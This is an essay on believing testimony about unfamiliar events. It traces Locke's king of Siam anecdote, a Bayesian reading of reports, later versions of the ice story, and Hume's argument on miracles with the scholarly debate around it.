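# Believing reports of what one has never experienced: from Locke's King of Siam to Hume on miracles, and to language models

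## The king of Siam and Locke's two grounds of belief

In philosophy, testimony is any spoken or written report that someone else offers as true. People depend on it for nearly everything they believe about distant countries, past centuries and the findings of science. Philosophers have long asked how a hearer should treat testimony about something unlike anything he has experienced. The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) gave the standard example in *An Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, published in London in 1690. Half a century later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume used much the same ideas in his argument against belief in miracles, and some of the replies to Hume drew on the new mathematics of probability.

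In *Of Probability* (*Essay*, book 4, chapter 15), Locke tells of a Dutch ambassador who entertained the king of Siam, now Thailand, by answering his curiosity about the peculiarities of Holland. The ambassador said that in cold weather the water there sometimes grew so hard that men walked on it, and that it would bear an elephant, if there were one. The king replied that he had believed the strange things he had heard so far because the ambassador seemed "a sober fair man", and then said, "but now I am sure you lie."

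The ambassador was telling the truth when he said that Dutch water freezes and that people walk on it. The elephant was his own conjecture, since he did not claim that anyone had tried it. So the king was wrong about the ice, but it is much harder to say whether he was wrong to think as he did. He had spent his life where water is always liquid, and his only evidence that it could freeze was one foreigner's word.

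### Two grounds of probability

Locke held that a person knows a truth when he perceives for himself how two ideas agree or disagree, either immediately or through a proof in which he sees that each step holds. He also knows what his senses are showing him, so a man who watches another man walk on the ice knows that it is happening. Most of what people think and act on is not knowledge in this sense and is at best probable. Locke defines probability as "the appearance of agreement upon fallible proofs".

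Locke's first illustration comes from geometry. One man follows the demonstration that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles, and so knows that they do. Another man hasn't followed it, but believes the conclusion because a mathematician of good reputation tells him so. He relies on the mathematician's habit of telling the truth, not on anything he has seen about triangles. The same proposition is certain for the first man and only probable for the second. Probability in Locke's sense therefore depends on the evidence a person has, and a Dutchman can be certain of something that a king in Siam has grounds to doubt.

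Locke gives two grounds for believing a report. The first is what he calls conformity with experience, meaning that the thing reported fits what the hearer has observed. The second is the testimony of people who vouch for what they have observed. To weigh testimony, a hearer should consider the number of witnesses, their integrity, their skill, the author's purpose if the testimony comes from a book, the consistency of the story's parts and circumstances, and any contrary testimony.

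The ambassador does fairly well on those six marks. He is only one witness, but the king had thought him honest, it takes no special skill to notice people walking on a frozen canal, the story is consistent, and Locke mentions no other traveller who had denied it. The king might have wondered about the ambassador's purpose, since a foreigner who wants to amuse a monarch has some reason to exaggerate, but Locke does not mention any such suspicion.

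Locke excludes the mere opinion of other people from the grounds for belief. If it were one, he writes, men would have reason to be "Heathens in Japan, Mahometans in Turkey, Papists in Spain" and Protestants in England. A witness counts because he has seen something or followed a proof, while someone who only shares the general opinion adds no evidence of his own.

Locke then imagines different people hearing about ice. An Englishman hears that a man in England walked on frozen water in the middle of a sharp winter. This fits so well with what people ordinarily observe that he is inclined to accept it straight away, unless something in the telling is plainly suspicious. When a man born between the tropics, who has never seen or heard of such a thing, hears the same report, "the whole probability relies on testimony". How firmly he believes it will depend on how many witnesses there are, how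 creditable they are and how free they are from any interest in deceiving him. Locke says that even a witness of "the most untainted credit" will hardly persuade a man whose experience has always been "quite contrary", and gives the king of Siam as his example.

It isn't obvious how the king differs from the other man of the tropics, since both have seen only liquid water. If that experience is no evidence about what happens in Holland, both should listen to the witnesses, and if it is evidence against ice, both should resist them. Locke does not say which it is, and Hume later had to draw this distinction in his own example of a prince.

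### The report in odds

Locke attached no numbers to any of this. Later writers could, with the help of a theorem that bears the name of Thomas Bayes, an English minister and mathematician whose essay on chances came out in 1763. The theorem needs three terms. The prior probability of an event is how probable it is for the hearer before he takes the report into account. The posterior probability is how probable it is for him once he has done so. The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the report is if the event happened than if it did not. When the hearer states his probabilities as odds, the theorem is a single multiplication:

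posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Or, with E for the event and R for the report:

Pr(E | R) / Pr(not-E | R) = [Pr(E) / Pr(not-E)] × [Pr(R | E) / Pr(R | not-E)]

The proof takes one line. The probability of E given R is Pr(E) × Pr(R | E) / Pr(R), and the probability of not-E given R is Pr(not-E) × Pr(R | not-E) / Pr(R). Dividing the first by the second cancels Pr(R).

Suppose a hearer gives a reported event prior odds of 1 to 99, a probability of 1 in 100, and the report is nine times likelier if the event happened than if it did not. The odds become 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of 1 in 12, about 8 per cent. The event is now roughly eight times as probable as before, but the hearer should still think it probably did not happen. He would need a likelihood ratio of 99 to reach even odds. A hearer who began at even odds would end at 9 to 1 in favour after the same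 report.

Locke's two grounds fit Bayes' rule fairly well. Conformity with experience mostly settles the prior, and the marks of good testimony bear on the likelihood ratio, because honest and competent witnesses seldom make a false positive report, meaning a report that a particular event happened when it did not. Locke's Englishman and the king of Siam can agree completely about the ambassador's character and apply the same rule, yet reach very different conclusions about the ice because their priors differ. This is a modern interpretation, and Locke doubted that anyone could measure such things.

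### Degrees of assent

The next chapter, *Of the Degrees of Assent*, is about how firmly a person should believe on these grounds. Locke begins with the easy cases, in which experience and testimony agree or at least do not conflict.

He calls the highest degree assurance. A report produces it when it matches the constant observation of the hearer and of everyone else, and all who mention the matter confirm it. His first example is a report, from all the Englishmen who mention it, that it froze in England last winter. He thinks a man could doubt this almost as little as that seven and four are eleven. Other examples are reports that fire warmed a man, or that iron sank in water and floated on quicksilver. People act on such beliefs as confidently as on a mathematical proof. In the previous chapter, Locke had used freezing water as his example of a report that the king of Siam could not believe.

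Confidence ranks below assurance and applies to things that experience shows to be so for the most part. Most men prefer their own advantage to the public's, so if every historian of the Roman emperor Tiberius writes that Tiberius did, it is extremely probable. The next degree covers matters that experience makes neither likely nor unlikely, such as whether a bird flew this way or that. Here the agreement of witnesses we have no reason to distrust is enough by itself, and Locke calls the resulting assent unavoidable. His examples include the existence of Rome and the fact that a general called Julius Caesar lived there and beat another called Pompey. Nothing in the nature of things makes these claims likely or unlikely, credible historians report them, and no writer contradicts them. So for Locke, good testimony alone can justify firm belief, provided that experience does not count against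 the report.

Testimony is harder to judge when it conflicts with experience. The philosopher of science John Earman, in *Hume's Abject Failure* (2000), treats the conflict between uniform experience and eyewitness testimony as the general problem, and the dispute over miracles as a special case of it. Locke thinks it impossible to lay down precise rules for such conflicts, because witnesses differ in temper, purpose and carefulness, and circumstances vary so much. A hearer can only weigh every particular and let his assent follow the balance, through "belief, conjecture, guess, doubt, wavering, distrust, disbelief". This is honest but doesn't help the king much, since he must weigh a good witness against a lifetime of seeing only liquid water without knowing how much weight to give either.

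Locke is more definite about second-hand reports. He points out that English courts accepted an attested copy of a record as proof but refused a copy of the copy, however credible the people who vouched for it. He thinks this practice is sound and draws from it the general rule that testimony has less force the further it is from the thing itself. A credible man who saw an event gives good proof, an equally credible man who heard about it from him gives weaker proof, and a third who heard it from the second gives weaker proof still. People misquote one another out of passion, interest, inattention, misunderstanding, or for no discoverable reason. A thousand later authors who repeat a single witness add no force to his testimony, because no probability can "rise higher than its first original".

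Locke complains that many people treat a claim that looked doubtful when first made as certain because it is old and often repeated. Later writers tried to calculate how much credibility a report loses each time it is passed on. Locke's ambassador was describing his own country's winters, so the king was probably hearing an eyewitness report, the strongest kind of testimony, rather than a repeated one.

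### Whether the king was right

Locke never judges the king. One can read the story as an example of reason working as it should, or as a dry remark about what people from hot countries will believe, and the text gives some support to both readings.

The context of the anecdote suggests that Locke thought the king's disbelief was reasonable. Just before the examples, Locke describes what the mind ought to do "if it will proceed rationally": examine all the grounds for and against, and believe in proportion to the balance. Then he writes "For example" and brings in the ice. It would be odd to illustrate rational procedure with a failure of it without warning the reader. *Locke, Essay IV.xiv-xv; xvi.1,3-14 Probability*, a set of university lecture notes, also takes the anecdote this way, as showing how much a person's own experience must count in the weighing. In the next chapter, Locke says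 that the grounds of probability work on a mind searching for truth only so far as they appear to it, and nothing in the king's life had made ice appear likely. A little further on, in a plea for tolerance, he asks how anyone can expect settled opinions to give way to the authority of a stranger, especially where there is some suspicion of interest or design. He is thinking of opinions that people have taken on trust, including religious ones, but the question also fits the king, to whom the Dutch ambassador was a stranger.

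The wording of Locke's examples suggests the opposite. He writes that a report "is like to find" more or less belief, and that the best witness will "scarce be able to find" it. These are predictions about how hearers will respond, and they can be accurate even if the hearers reason badly. Locke also asks for "diligence, attention, and exactness" when testimony contradicts common experience, but the king, as far as the story goes, replied on the spot when he could have sent for another Dutchman and questioned him separately.

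The king also said he was "sure" the ambassador was lying. Earlier in the *Essay Concerning Humane Understanding*, in a chapter on the improvement of knowledge, Locke considers a lump of gold. If he tries it and finds it malleable, he knows that this lump is malleable, but not that any other yellow, heavy, fusible body is, because he cannot see a necessary connection between those qualities and malleability. Long practice with experiments helps a man guess better about untried samples, but his guesses are still "judgment and opinion, not knowledge and certainty". The same must hold for water. The king had tried a great deal of it, but all of it was warm, so he was entitled to a strong opinion about water in a Dutch January but not to certainty.

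Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. It multiplies the prior odds by a likelihood ratio, and if both are above zero, the result is too. After the report, the king could be certain that ice did not exist only if he had been certain of it before, or if he thought that nobody who had really seen ice could say so. Locke's remarks on gold rule out the first possibility, and the second is absurd.

The king's use of the word "lie" is easier to defend. A false report can come from a mistaken witness as well as a dishonest one, which is why Locke lists skill separately from integrity. But the ambassador would hardly be mistaken about whether his countrymen walk on their canals in winter. If there was no ice, he was lying, or at least joking. The king's inference from "no ice" to "liar" is sound, but he was wrong to be certain that there was no ice.

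Locke, in *Of Wrong Assent, or Error*, defines error as a mistake of judgment in giving assent to something that is not true. By that definition the king erred, since he believed that the ambassador was lying. He may still have handled his evidence well, because a sensible judgment of probability can turn out to be wrong. Locke insists that in matters of probability people can rarely be sure that there is no evidence "behind, and yet unseen" that would outweigh what they have. By Locke's own principles, then, the king was probably entitled to distrust the story, even strongly, but not to be certain that it was false. Locke may not have meant the anecdote to judge the king at all, and may only have wanted a vivid example of how belief depends on experience.

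### Analogy and miracles

The rules so far apply to things that somebody could observe and report, but Locke also considers things that nobody can. These include angels and other spirits, any plants or intelligent inhabitants there may be on the planets, and the hidden workings by which a magnet draws iron or a candle gives heat. No one can testify to these, so the only ground left for belief is conformity with experience, which Locke applies by analogy with what people have observed. Rubbing two bodies hard together makes them hot and sometimes sets them on fire, which gives some reason to think that heat is a violent agitation of the tiny parts of matter. Velvet and watered silk change colour with the arrangement of their visible parts, so perhaps all colour comes from an arrangement of parts too small to see. Locke also argues that since living things descend by small steps from man to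 the lowest creatures, they probably also ascend by small steps above man, through ranks of intelligent beings, towards God.

Locke thinks that careful use of analogy often leads to discoveries that would otherwise stay hidden, but he does not suggest that it could have helped the king. People can see and report Dutch ice, so in Locke's scheme it belongs with testimony.

Locke makes one exception to the rule that the strangeness of an event counts against a report of it. When a supernatural event suits the purposes of God, who can change the course of nature, its strangeness does not make fair testimony about it less worthy of belief. The event may even be more credible the further it lies from ordinary observation. Locke says that well-attested miracles are credible themselves and also add credibility to other truths that need confirmation.

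This looks like special pleading, and he gives the reasoning only in outline. The lecture notes *Locke, Essay IV.xiv-xv; xvi.1,3-14 Probability* fill it in. Locke held that one can demonstrate the existence of God, and he took God to be benevolent. A benevolent God would tell people things they badly need to know and could not find out for themselves, and there may be such things, for example that an afterlife awaits them with rewards and punishments. But anyone can claim to bring a message from God, so the message needs an extraordinary sign that only God could give. One should therefore expect that at some time, probably early in history, extraordinary events did accompany true revelations. This argument raises the prior probability of a miracle, because a resurrection is much less improbable as confirmation of a message that a good God had every reason to send than as something that just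 happens.

Given the premises, that is a respectable argument. Locke still requires fair testimony, and he adds that assent to a revelation can be no firmer than the evidence that it is one. The argument is weaker when applied to a particular miracle. If God has reasons to send signs, some reports of signs are probably true. But people who invent miracles also give them edifying purposes, so a suitable purpose makes a false report more likely too, and does little to distinguish the true reports from the false. The exception also doesn't cover ice on a Dutch canal, which serves no religious end. Strangely, then, a king who followed Locke's rules exactly might have had better reason to believe that a prophet walked on water than that Dutchmen walked on ice.

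Earman points out that Locke's notion of a miracle was relative to the observer. An event that goes beyond what one spectator takes to be the course of nature may be routine for another. If the king had visited Amsterdam in January and attributed the frozen water to a god, he might have counted as the witness of a miracle, even though the ice was ordinary to the people skating on it.

### Locke's travel books and other versions of the story

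Locke names no source for the anecdote. He could have read it or heard it from a traveller, and he had unusual opportunities for both. Di Biase (2022), in *Locke and Travel Literature*, reports that Locke owned 195 travel books when he died, one of the largest such collections assembled in Britain until then. Among them was the French abbé de Choisy's account of his voyage to Siam. That book is an obvious place to look for the story, but owning it doesn't show that Locke found the story there, and Choisy travelled with a French embassy, while the ambassador in the story is Dutch.

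Locke also questioned travellers. The chemist Robert Boyle and the Royal Society, England's new scientific academy, drew up lists of questions for people who had been abroad. Daniel Carey, in an article in Di Biase's collection, describes how Locke adopted this practice and extended it from natural history to foreign religions. In his 1693 book on education, Locke imagined himself and his reader set down in Japan, where they, as the ignorant foreigners, would ask "a thousand Questions" that a haughty Japanese would find idle. Locke learned much of what he believed about the rest of the world from the kind of testimony that the king refused, and he responded to strange reports by asking for more of them.

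Stories of this type were in circulation long before the *Essay*. Earman quotes one from Thomas More, the English statesman and Catholic martyr, whose *Dialogue Concerning Heresies* first appeared in 1529. More was arguing against people who dismissed reports of miracles as contrary to nature and reason. He imagines a man of India who has never left his country and has seen countless black people but never a white one. The man might well suppose that it is against human nature to be white. If he therefore decides that everyone else in the world is lying when they tell him otherwise, More asks, who is in the wrong, the man who trusts his reason and nature, or the people who tell him the truth? More plainly expects his reader to blame the man of India, which is easy to do because the man disbelieves the whole world, whereas Locke's king disbelieves only one ambassador.

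Thomas Sherlock, an Anglican bishop, used the example of ice in *The Tryal of the Witnesses of the Resurrection of Jesus* (1729), a mock trial in which lawyers argue over whether the apostles gave false evidence. One side maintains that no testimony could establish something contrary to the course of nature. The other replies that, on this principle, a man who lives in a warm climate and has never seen ice ought not to believe on any evidence that rivers freeze in cold countries. Sherlock treats this as a refutation, because the rule would forbid the man to believe what every Englishman knows.

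Joseph Butler, another bishop, judged the hearer less harshly. In the introduction to *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), he describes a prince from a warm climate who has always seen water fluid and naturally concludes by analogy that it never becomes hard. The English also reason by analogy, Butler says, but from different observations, so they take it for granted that there will be frost on some day in January. For Butler, the prince reasons as people ordinarily do but has too limited a set of observations. This is close to Locke's account of the two grounds, except that Butler applies analogy to ice, while Locke had reserved it for things we cannot observe.

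By the 1740s, an English reader could have met the man who had never seen ice as an example of stubbornness, as a refutation of sceptics and as an ordinary reasoner with limited data. An Indian prince who refuses to believe in frost appears in the 1750 edition of Hume's essay on miracles, and Earman has no doubt that the prince is based on Locke's king. Hume had first published the essay two years earlier, and in it he had already used the conflict between experience and testimony to argue against believing reports of miracles, the one class of strange reports that Locke had tried to protect.

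## Hume's argument that reports must be weighed against experience

Hume's essay "Of Miracles" is section 10 of *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Part I is about how to weigh any report against experience, and Part II is about actual reports of miracles. *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* (Fogelin, 2003) recounts that Hume had planned to discuss miracles in his first book, the *Treatise of Human Nature*, but omitted them out of prudence.

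Hume begins *Of Miracles* with an argument he credits to John Tillotson, an archbishop of Canterbury, against the Catholic doctrine that Christ is really present in the bread of the Mass. The apostles saw Christ's miracles, so their evidence was at best as good as the senses, and it grew weaker as they passed it on. A man at Mass sees bread, and since weaker evidence can't destroy stronger, he should reject the doctrine even if scripture plainly taught it. Hume says he has found a similar argument, which will be "an everlasting check to all kinds of superstitious delusion".

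### The premises of Part I

Hume's argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Experience is the only guide to matters of fact, and it sometimes misleads.
2. A wise person therefore proportions belief to the evidence, setting the experience on one side against the experience on the other.
3. People trust witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually agree with the facts, and for no other reason.
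4. When a witness reports something unusual, the hearer's experience of witnesses counts for the report and his experience of the world counts against it.
5. He should subtract the weaker experience from the stronger, and believe only as firmly as the remainder allows.
6. Uniform experience establishes the laws of nature, and a miracle is a violation of one of those laws.
7. The experience against a miracle is therefore as strong as experience can be, and only a still stronger proof from testimony could make the miracle credible.

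Hume begins by arguing that someone who expects better weather in a week of June than in a week of December reasons well, even if the June week turns out wet. He can't complain that experience misled him, because he already knew from experience that weather varies.

Hume's argument depends more on the premise about witnesses, which his critics soon attacked. He thinks we trust people because we have found that they remember things tolerably well, generally incline to the truth, and feel ashamed when caught lying. Without that experience, he argues, we would have no confidence in testimony, and we have none in the word of a delirious man or a known liar. Locke had kept testimony separate from conformity with experience, but Hume derives the authority of testimony from experience too, so he can weigh one against the other.

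Hume's account of how to weigh the evidence is less satisfactory. He says that our expectation is doubtful when a hundred experiments support one side and fifty the other, and fairly strong when the split is a hundred to one. To find "the exact force of the superior evidence", we deduct the smaller number from the greater. Taken literally, this can't be right, because a hundred cases against fifty and 1,050 against 1,000 both leave a remainder of fifty, though the first record is two to one in favour of the event and the second is nearly even. Hume may have meant only that contrary evidence should weaken confidence, which hardly anyone would deny, but he returns to subtraction at the end of the essay, where he says that for popular religions the remainder is nothing.

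Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, objects to weighing two separate bodies of evidence against each other, and argues that we should ask which hypothesis all the evidence supports together. Suppose a naturalist has seen a hundred swans, all white, and a careful colleague reports a black one. The hundred swans may support "the next swan is white" more strongly than the colleague's word alone supports "there is a black swan". Given both pieces of evidence, the naturalist may still do better to believe in the black swan, because the white ones give him no reason to think that a careful colleague would report a black swan that wasn't there. Langtry points out that scientists don't normally dismiss a colleague's experimental result as error or fraud just because past experience strongly supports the theory it contradicts. Astronomers may even give up a theory because of an observation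 that nobody repeats for decades. Hume could drop the subtraction and still hold that the strangeness of an event counts against a report of it, although that claim also has difficulties.

As evidence that people already reason this way, Hume offers a Roman proverb, which he takes from Plutarch: "I should not believe such a story were it told me by Cato." Cato was a politician known for his honesty, and Romans were using the saying while he was still alive. Someone who says this trusts Cato but finds the story too incredible to believe even on his word. Hume's next example is the Indian prince who refused to believe in frost. Hume thought he "reasoned justly".

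### Proof, probability and the maxim

Hume gives "proof" and "probability" his own meanings, using them for two kinds of argument from experience. A probability rests on mixed experience and leaves some doubt. A proof rests on experience so extensive and uniform that it leaves none, such as our experience that all men die, that lead does not hang in the air by itself and that fire consumes wood. Unlike a demonstration in geometry, such a proof can have a conclusion that turns out to be false, and there can be a proof on each side of the same question.

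In *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, the Hume scholar Millican doubts that the line between proofs and probable arguments is as sharp as Hume suggests. Enough probable arguments that point the same way ought to outweigh a single proof, and Hume allows that some proofs are stronger than others.

Hume applies the idea of conflicting proofs to miracles, and defines a miracle as "a violation of the laws of nature". A dead man coming to life would be a miracle, "because that has never been observed, in any age or country", whereas the sudden death of a man who seemed healthy is not, because people have often seen that happen. Uniform experience is therefore a proof against a miracle. Hume then supposes, for the sake of argument, that the witnesses are so good that their testimony, "considered apart and in itself", is also a proof. We must then accept the stronger proof, but with less confidence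 because of the weaker one.

Hume therefore concludes with the maxim that "no testimony is sufficient to establish a miracle" unless it is "of such a kind, that its falsehood would be more miraculous, than the fact" it is meant to establish. Even then, the experience against the miracle offsets part of the testimony's force, and the hearer may keep only as much assurance as the difference allows.

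Hume applies his maxim to the case of someone who tells him they saw a dead man restored to life. He asks whether it is more probable that this person is deceiving him or has been deceived, or that the event really happened, and he will "always reject the greater miracle". So "more miraculous" seems to mean something like "less probable", as Millican reads it, though philosophers still argue about how to state the maxim in terms of probability.

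The maxim specifies what a hearer should compare, but he must still judge how likely the particular witnesses are to be lying or mistaken. Part I contains little to help him do this beyond a short list of suspicious signs, such as disagreement among witnesses, hesitation or an interest in the matter.

### Why people report wonders

At the start of Part II, Hume says he was "a great deal too liberal" in supposing that testimony for a miracle might amount to a full proof, because no miracle has ever had testimony so good. This is a claim about what has happened, and a theory of evidence can't establish it. A reader could accept every premise of Part I and still believe that Jesus rose from the dead, if she thought the apostles were good enough witnesses. To rule this out, Hume has to turn to history and psychology. In terms of Bayes' theorem, he is mostly arguing about the likelihood ratio,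 and in particular about how often people report miracles that didn't happen.

To be fully assured of a reported miracle, Hume wants enough witnesses, with enough sense and education to rule out delusion and enough integrity to rule out deceit. They should have a reputation to lose, and the event should take place in public in a celebrated part of the world, where a fraud would certainly be exposed. Locke had already listed the number, integrity and skill of witnesses. Hume adds what they would lose by lying and how likely they are to be caught. A good deal of ordinary history would fail this standard, but it does not usually report events that violate a law of nature.

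Hume then argues that the pleasure of surprise and wonder inclines people to believe marvellous stories. He says they readily reject a story that is unusual in an ordinary degree, but more readily accept one that is utterly absurd and miraculous, because of the very absurdity that should make them reject it. Even people who don't believe such a story enjoy passing it on and amazing others. Hume thinks this pleasure also explains why people listen eagerly to travellers' tales of sea monsters and strange men, and why gossip about marriages spreads at home. When two young people of equal rank in a country town meet twice, he says, the whole neighbourhood concludes that they are engaged.

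The pleasure of telling wonders can make reports of them weaker evidence, even though people enjoy telling true wonders as well as false ones. Suppose that without this pleasure, nine in ten people who witnessed a wonder would report it, and one in a thousand who had witnessed nothing would report one anyway. The likelihood ratio is 900. If the pleasure makes every real witness speak up but also raises the rate of false reports to one in twenty, the ratio falls to 20, because most witnesses were already reporting what they saw, while false reports were rare and had much more room to increase.

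Hume thinks reports are even less reliable when religion is involved. A believer may imagine he sees what isn't there, or may know his story is false and tell it with the best intentions for the sake of a holy cause. Vanity and self-interest also encourage false reports, since few temptations are greater than appearing as an ambassador from heaven. The audience is often unable to examine the evidence, and on sacred subjects it may refuse on principle to try.

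Hume also says that reports of miracles are most common among "ignorant and barbarous nations". His example is Alexander, a false prophet of the second century, who started out in Paphlagonia, in Asia Minor, among people whom the satirist Lucian described as extremely stupid. Admirers exaggerated the story as they spread it abroad, and people at a distance could not check it. Eventually the emperor Marcus Aurelius relied on Alexander's prophecies for the success of a military expedition. Hume's point about distance is a good one and agrees with what Locke said about hearsay, but his point about barbarous nations is weaker and does not fit well with his next cases, which come from Alexandria, a Spanish cathedral city and Paris.

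Hume's last general reason for doubting reports of miracles is that those from different religions cancel each other out. The religions of ancient Rome, Turkey, Siam and China can't all be true, so a miracle that supports one of them counts against the others and the miracles that support them. He compares this to a trial in which two witnesses accuse a man of a crime and two others swear that he was two hundred leagues away at the time.

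The comparison is faulty, because one man can't be in two places at once, but a cure in Alexandria and a cure in Mecca could both have happened. Millican also thinks the argument is technically wrong, though he keeps a weaker version of it. Most religions that make claims about supernatural agents are incompatible with one another, so most must be mistaken. A kind of evidence that supports so many mistaken religions deserves little trust.

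### Vespasian, Saragossa and the Abbé Paris

Hume then describes some miracles with unusually good witnesses. The Roman historian Tacitus reports that the emperor Vespasian, in Alexandria, cured a blind man with his spittle and a lame man with a touch of his foot, after the god Serapis had told the men in a vision to go to him. Hume sets out the case for believing the report. Vespasian was a grave and honest man who never pretended to be divine, and Tacitus was a contemporary whom people suspected, if anything, of atheism. The eyewitnesses kept to their story after Vespasian's family had lost the throne and could no longer reward them for a lie. Hume concludes that one could hardly imagine stronger evidence "for so gross and so palpable a falsehood".

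The second story comes from Cardinal de Retz, a French politician who fled to Spain and passed through Saragossa. In the cathedral there he saw a man with two legs who had served for seven years as a doorkeeper. All the canons of the church assured him that the man used to have only one leg and had recovered the other by rubbing holy oil on the stump. The townspeople said the same. Hume thinks it hard to see how anyone could fake this, and he praises the cardinal for dismissing the story without investigating how it arose. The cardinal may not deserve the praise because, according to *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles*, he never says that he disbelieved the story, and Hume infers his disbelief from his reputation as a libertine.

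Hume's most fully developed case was recent. François de Pâris, whom Hume calls the Abbé Paris, belonged to the Jansenists, a strict Catholic party that the Jesuits and the French government opposed. In the 1720s and 1730s people reported that his tomb in Paris cured the sick, the deaf and the blind. Witnesses of good standing swore to many of the cures before judges of unquestioned integrity. When opponents tried to discredit the cure of a Mademoiselle le Franc, 120 witnesses came forward to support it. The head of the Paris police, who had full powers to suppress the affair, seized and questioned witnesses but never got anything satisfactory against them.

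A physician called Silva examined another of the women, Marguerite Thibault. He declared that she could not have been as ill as the witnesses said, because nobody could have recovered so completely in so short a time. Her supporters replied that her recovery was a miracle and that his evidence was the best proof of it. Hume thought Silva reasoned like a man of sense. The two sides disagreed about whether a law of nature could have failed. Examining her again would not have settled that, because they already agreed that she was well and that people do not normally recover so fast.

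Hume's only reply to this "cloud of witnesses" is "the absolute impossibility or miraculous nature of the events", which he says will be enough for reasonable people.

Hume's praise of the witnesses to the Paris cures is puzzling, because a few pages earlier he had said that no miracle ever had enough witnesses of good sense, integrity and reputation in a celebrated part of the world. The naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace found it almost incredible that the same man had written both passages. *Hume on the Best Attested Miracles* explains the contradiction by considering Hume's readers. In 1745 an army that wanted to put a Catholic king on the British throne occupied Edinburgh, and hostility to Catholics in Britain rose to its highest point of the century. Hume could rely on Protestant readers to reject the Paris cures without being persuaded. The more he praised the witnesses, the more awkward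 this became for those readers, because he thought the evidence for the miracles of the Bible was a good deal worse, and if they were right to reject the cures, they should reject the biblical miracles too.

The origin of Hume's argument supports this explanation. In a letter to George Campbell, a Scottish minister who had written against him, Hume recalled walking in the cloisters of the Jesuit college at La Flèche, in France, with a Jesuit who was telling him about a miracle in their convent. Hume thought of his argument on the spot, and it left the Jesuit at a loss. Then the Jesuit said that it couldn't be sound, because it would count equally against the Gospels. Hume told Campbell, no doubt ironically, that he had "thought proper to admit" this as a sufficient answer.

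This is a clever argument against people who already disbelieve in Catholic miracles, but they can try to show that the biblical evidence is better, or accept that something strange happened and blame the devil. The reformer John Calvin, whom *Hume and Catholic Miracles* quotes, had called the miracles that Catholics appealed to "sheer delusions of Satan", and Hume reports that the Jansenists' Catholic opponents had to resort to witchcraft as an explanation. The argument would not have troubled a Jansenist, who believed in both sets of miracles.

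### Whether any testimony could be enough

Scholars disagree about how much Hume is claiming. On the traditional reading, which Larmer (2009) defends in *Interpreting Hume on miracles*, Hume means that no testimony, however good, could make it reasonable to believe in a miracle. Hume says that experience counts against a miracle as completely as it could count against anything, and that only a superior proof could overcome it. Larmer argues that those who think Hume allowed that testimony could be good enough need to explain how there could be a superior proof. Larmer also points to the remark about the Paris cures, where Hume grants that the witnesses are excellent but rejects their reports because the events are impossible.

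Fogelin calls this a misreading. He argues that Hume never says testimony could not establish a miracle, and that Part II is essential to the argument because Hume says only there how good the testimony for miracles has been. If Part I had already ruled out every possible witness, the quality of the actual ones would not matter.

*Hume's Argument Against Miracles (Part One)* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2015) sets out two tests for assessing a report that Fogelin finds in Part I of Hume's essay. Under the direct test, a report is more credible if there are many witnesses, they agree, they are honest and disinterested, and they speak without hesitation or too much vehemence. Under the reverse test, if the reported event is very improbable, that counts against the testimony, however good the witnesses seem. A report of frost in England from several honest neighbours passes both tests, and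 a known liar's story of a resurrection fails both. The king of Siam's case was harder because the ambassador did fairly well on the direct test but his report of ice did badly on the reverse one.

On this reading, Part I describes the most extreme conflict, between perfect witnesses and a violated law of nature. The maxim requires the hearer to compare the two but does not determine the result in advance. In Part II Hume argues that this conflict has never occurred, because the witnesses to actual miracles also fail the direct test. He therefore never has to decide whether perfect witnesses would outweigh the law. The weak point is again the tomb in Paris, where he seems to accept that the witnesses pass the direct test and to rely only on the reverse test.

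Fogelin had once held almost the opposite view. In *What Hume Actually Said About Miracles* (1990), he argued from the phrases about a "direct and full proof" that Hume does offer an a priori argument, one that needs no inquiry into particular cases, against the existence of miracles. A careful reader found both positions in the same few paragraphs, which suggests that the disagreement comes partly from the text itself.

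Hume made one revision that bears on the dispute. In the early editions he denied that testimony "can ever possibly amount" even to a probability in favour of a miracle, let alone a proof. In the edition of 1768 he changed this to "has ever amounted", which turned a claim about what testimony could do into one about what it had done so far. He presumably thought the old claim too strong. He also says that some violations of the usual course of nature might "admit of proof from human testimony", and imagines eight days of worldwide darkness as an example. A defender of the traditional reading can reply that the darkness may not be a true miracle, and that Hume left the strong language of Part I unchanged.

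A review of Fogelin's *A Defense of Hume on Miracles* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews takes a position in between. It accepts his account of how the two parts fit together but denies that Hume's argument could ever lead to belief in a miracle. With a full proof on each side, the hearer can at most suspend judgment. He may later find a flaw in the testimony, revise his idea of the law, or notice something about the event that brings it under the law, but he would not come to believe in a miracle in any of these cases. The reviewer thinks that "more miraculous" can only be rhetoric, because an event either violates a law or does not. One of Hume's footnotes supports this objection. He says there that raising a feather, when the wind is just too weak to lift it, is as real a miracle as raising a house.

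Fogelin is probably right about what Hume wanted to claim, at least by 1768. But Hume allows that testimony could provide a superior proof without explaining what would make it superior, so the reviewer and Larmer have good reason to doubt that Hume's argument leaves as much room for such a proof as he says.

### Whether Hume assumes his conclusion

Many critics have accused Hume of assuming what he set out to prove. The obvious target is his statement that nobody has ever observed a dead man come to life "in any age or country". Christians believe that people observed this in Judea. Schmitt (2012), in *Hume on Miracles*, reports that the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe pointed out that the claim is arbitrary. If Hume counts the resurrection of Jesus among the cases in which the dead stayed dead, his argument is plainly circular. Millican assumes that he does not, and takes him to be arguing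 from the absence of any recent, well-attested case.

Another objection is that Hume's definition makes miracles impossible. If a law of nature has no exceptions, and a miracle is an exception to a law of nature, then no miracle can occur and there is no need to examine witnesses. *The Everlasting Check* answers this well. When Hume calls an event a miracle, he means that it conflicts with a regularity we judge to be a law because we have a tremendous amount of evidence for it. That judgment could be mistaken, so the definition alone does not settle whether the event happened.

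Earman takes Hume to rely on the straight rule of induction, which says that if m of n observed cases have had some feature, the probability that the next case will have it is m/n. When all n cases have had it, the probability is 1. A miracle would then have a prior probability of zero, and by Bayes' theorem no testimony could raise it. Fogelin denies that Hume held this rule. Schmitt is inclined to agree with Fogelin, but thinks that some of Hume's phrases, such as "absolute impossibility", depend on it anyway. Schmitt's own objection, which does not depend on the rule, is that Hume gives no reason for treating the regularity of nature as absolute. The nature we experience might be generally regular with a few violations, as people who report miracles say it is.

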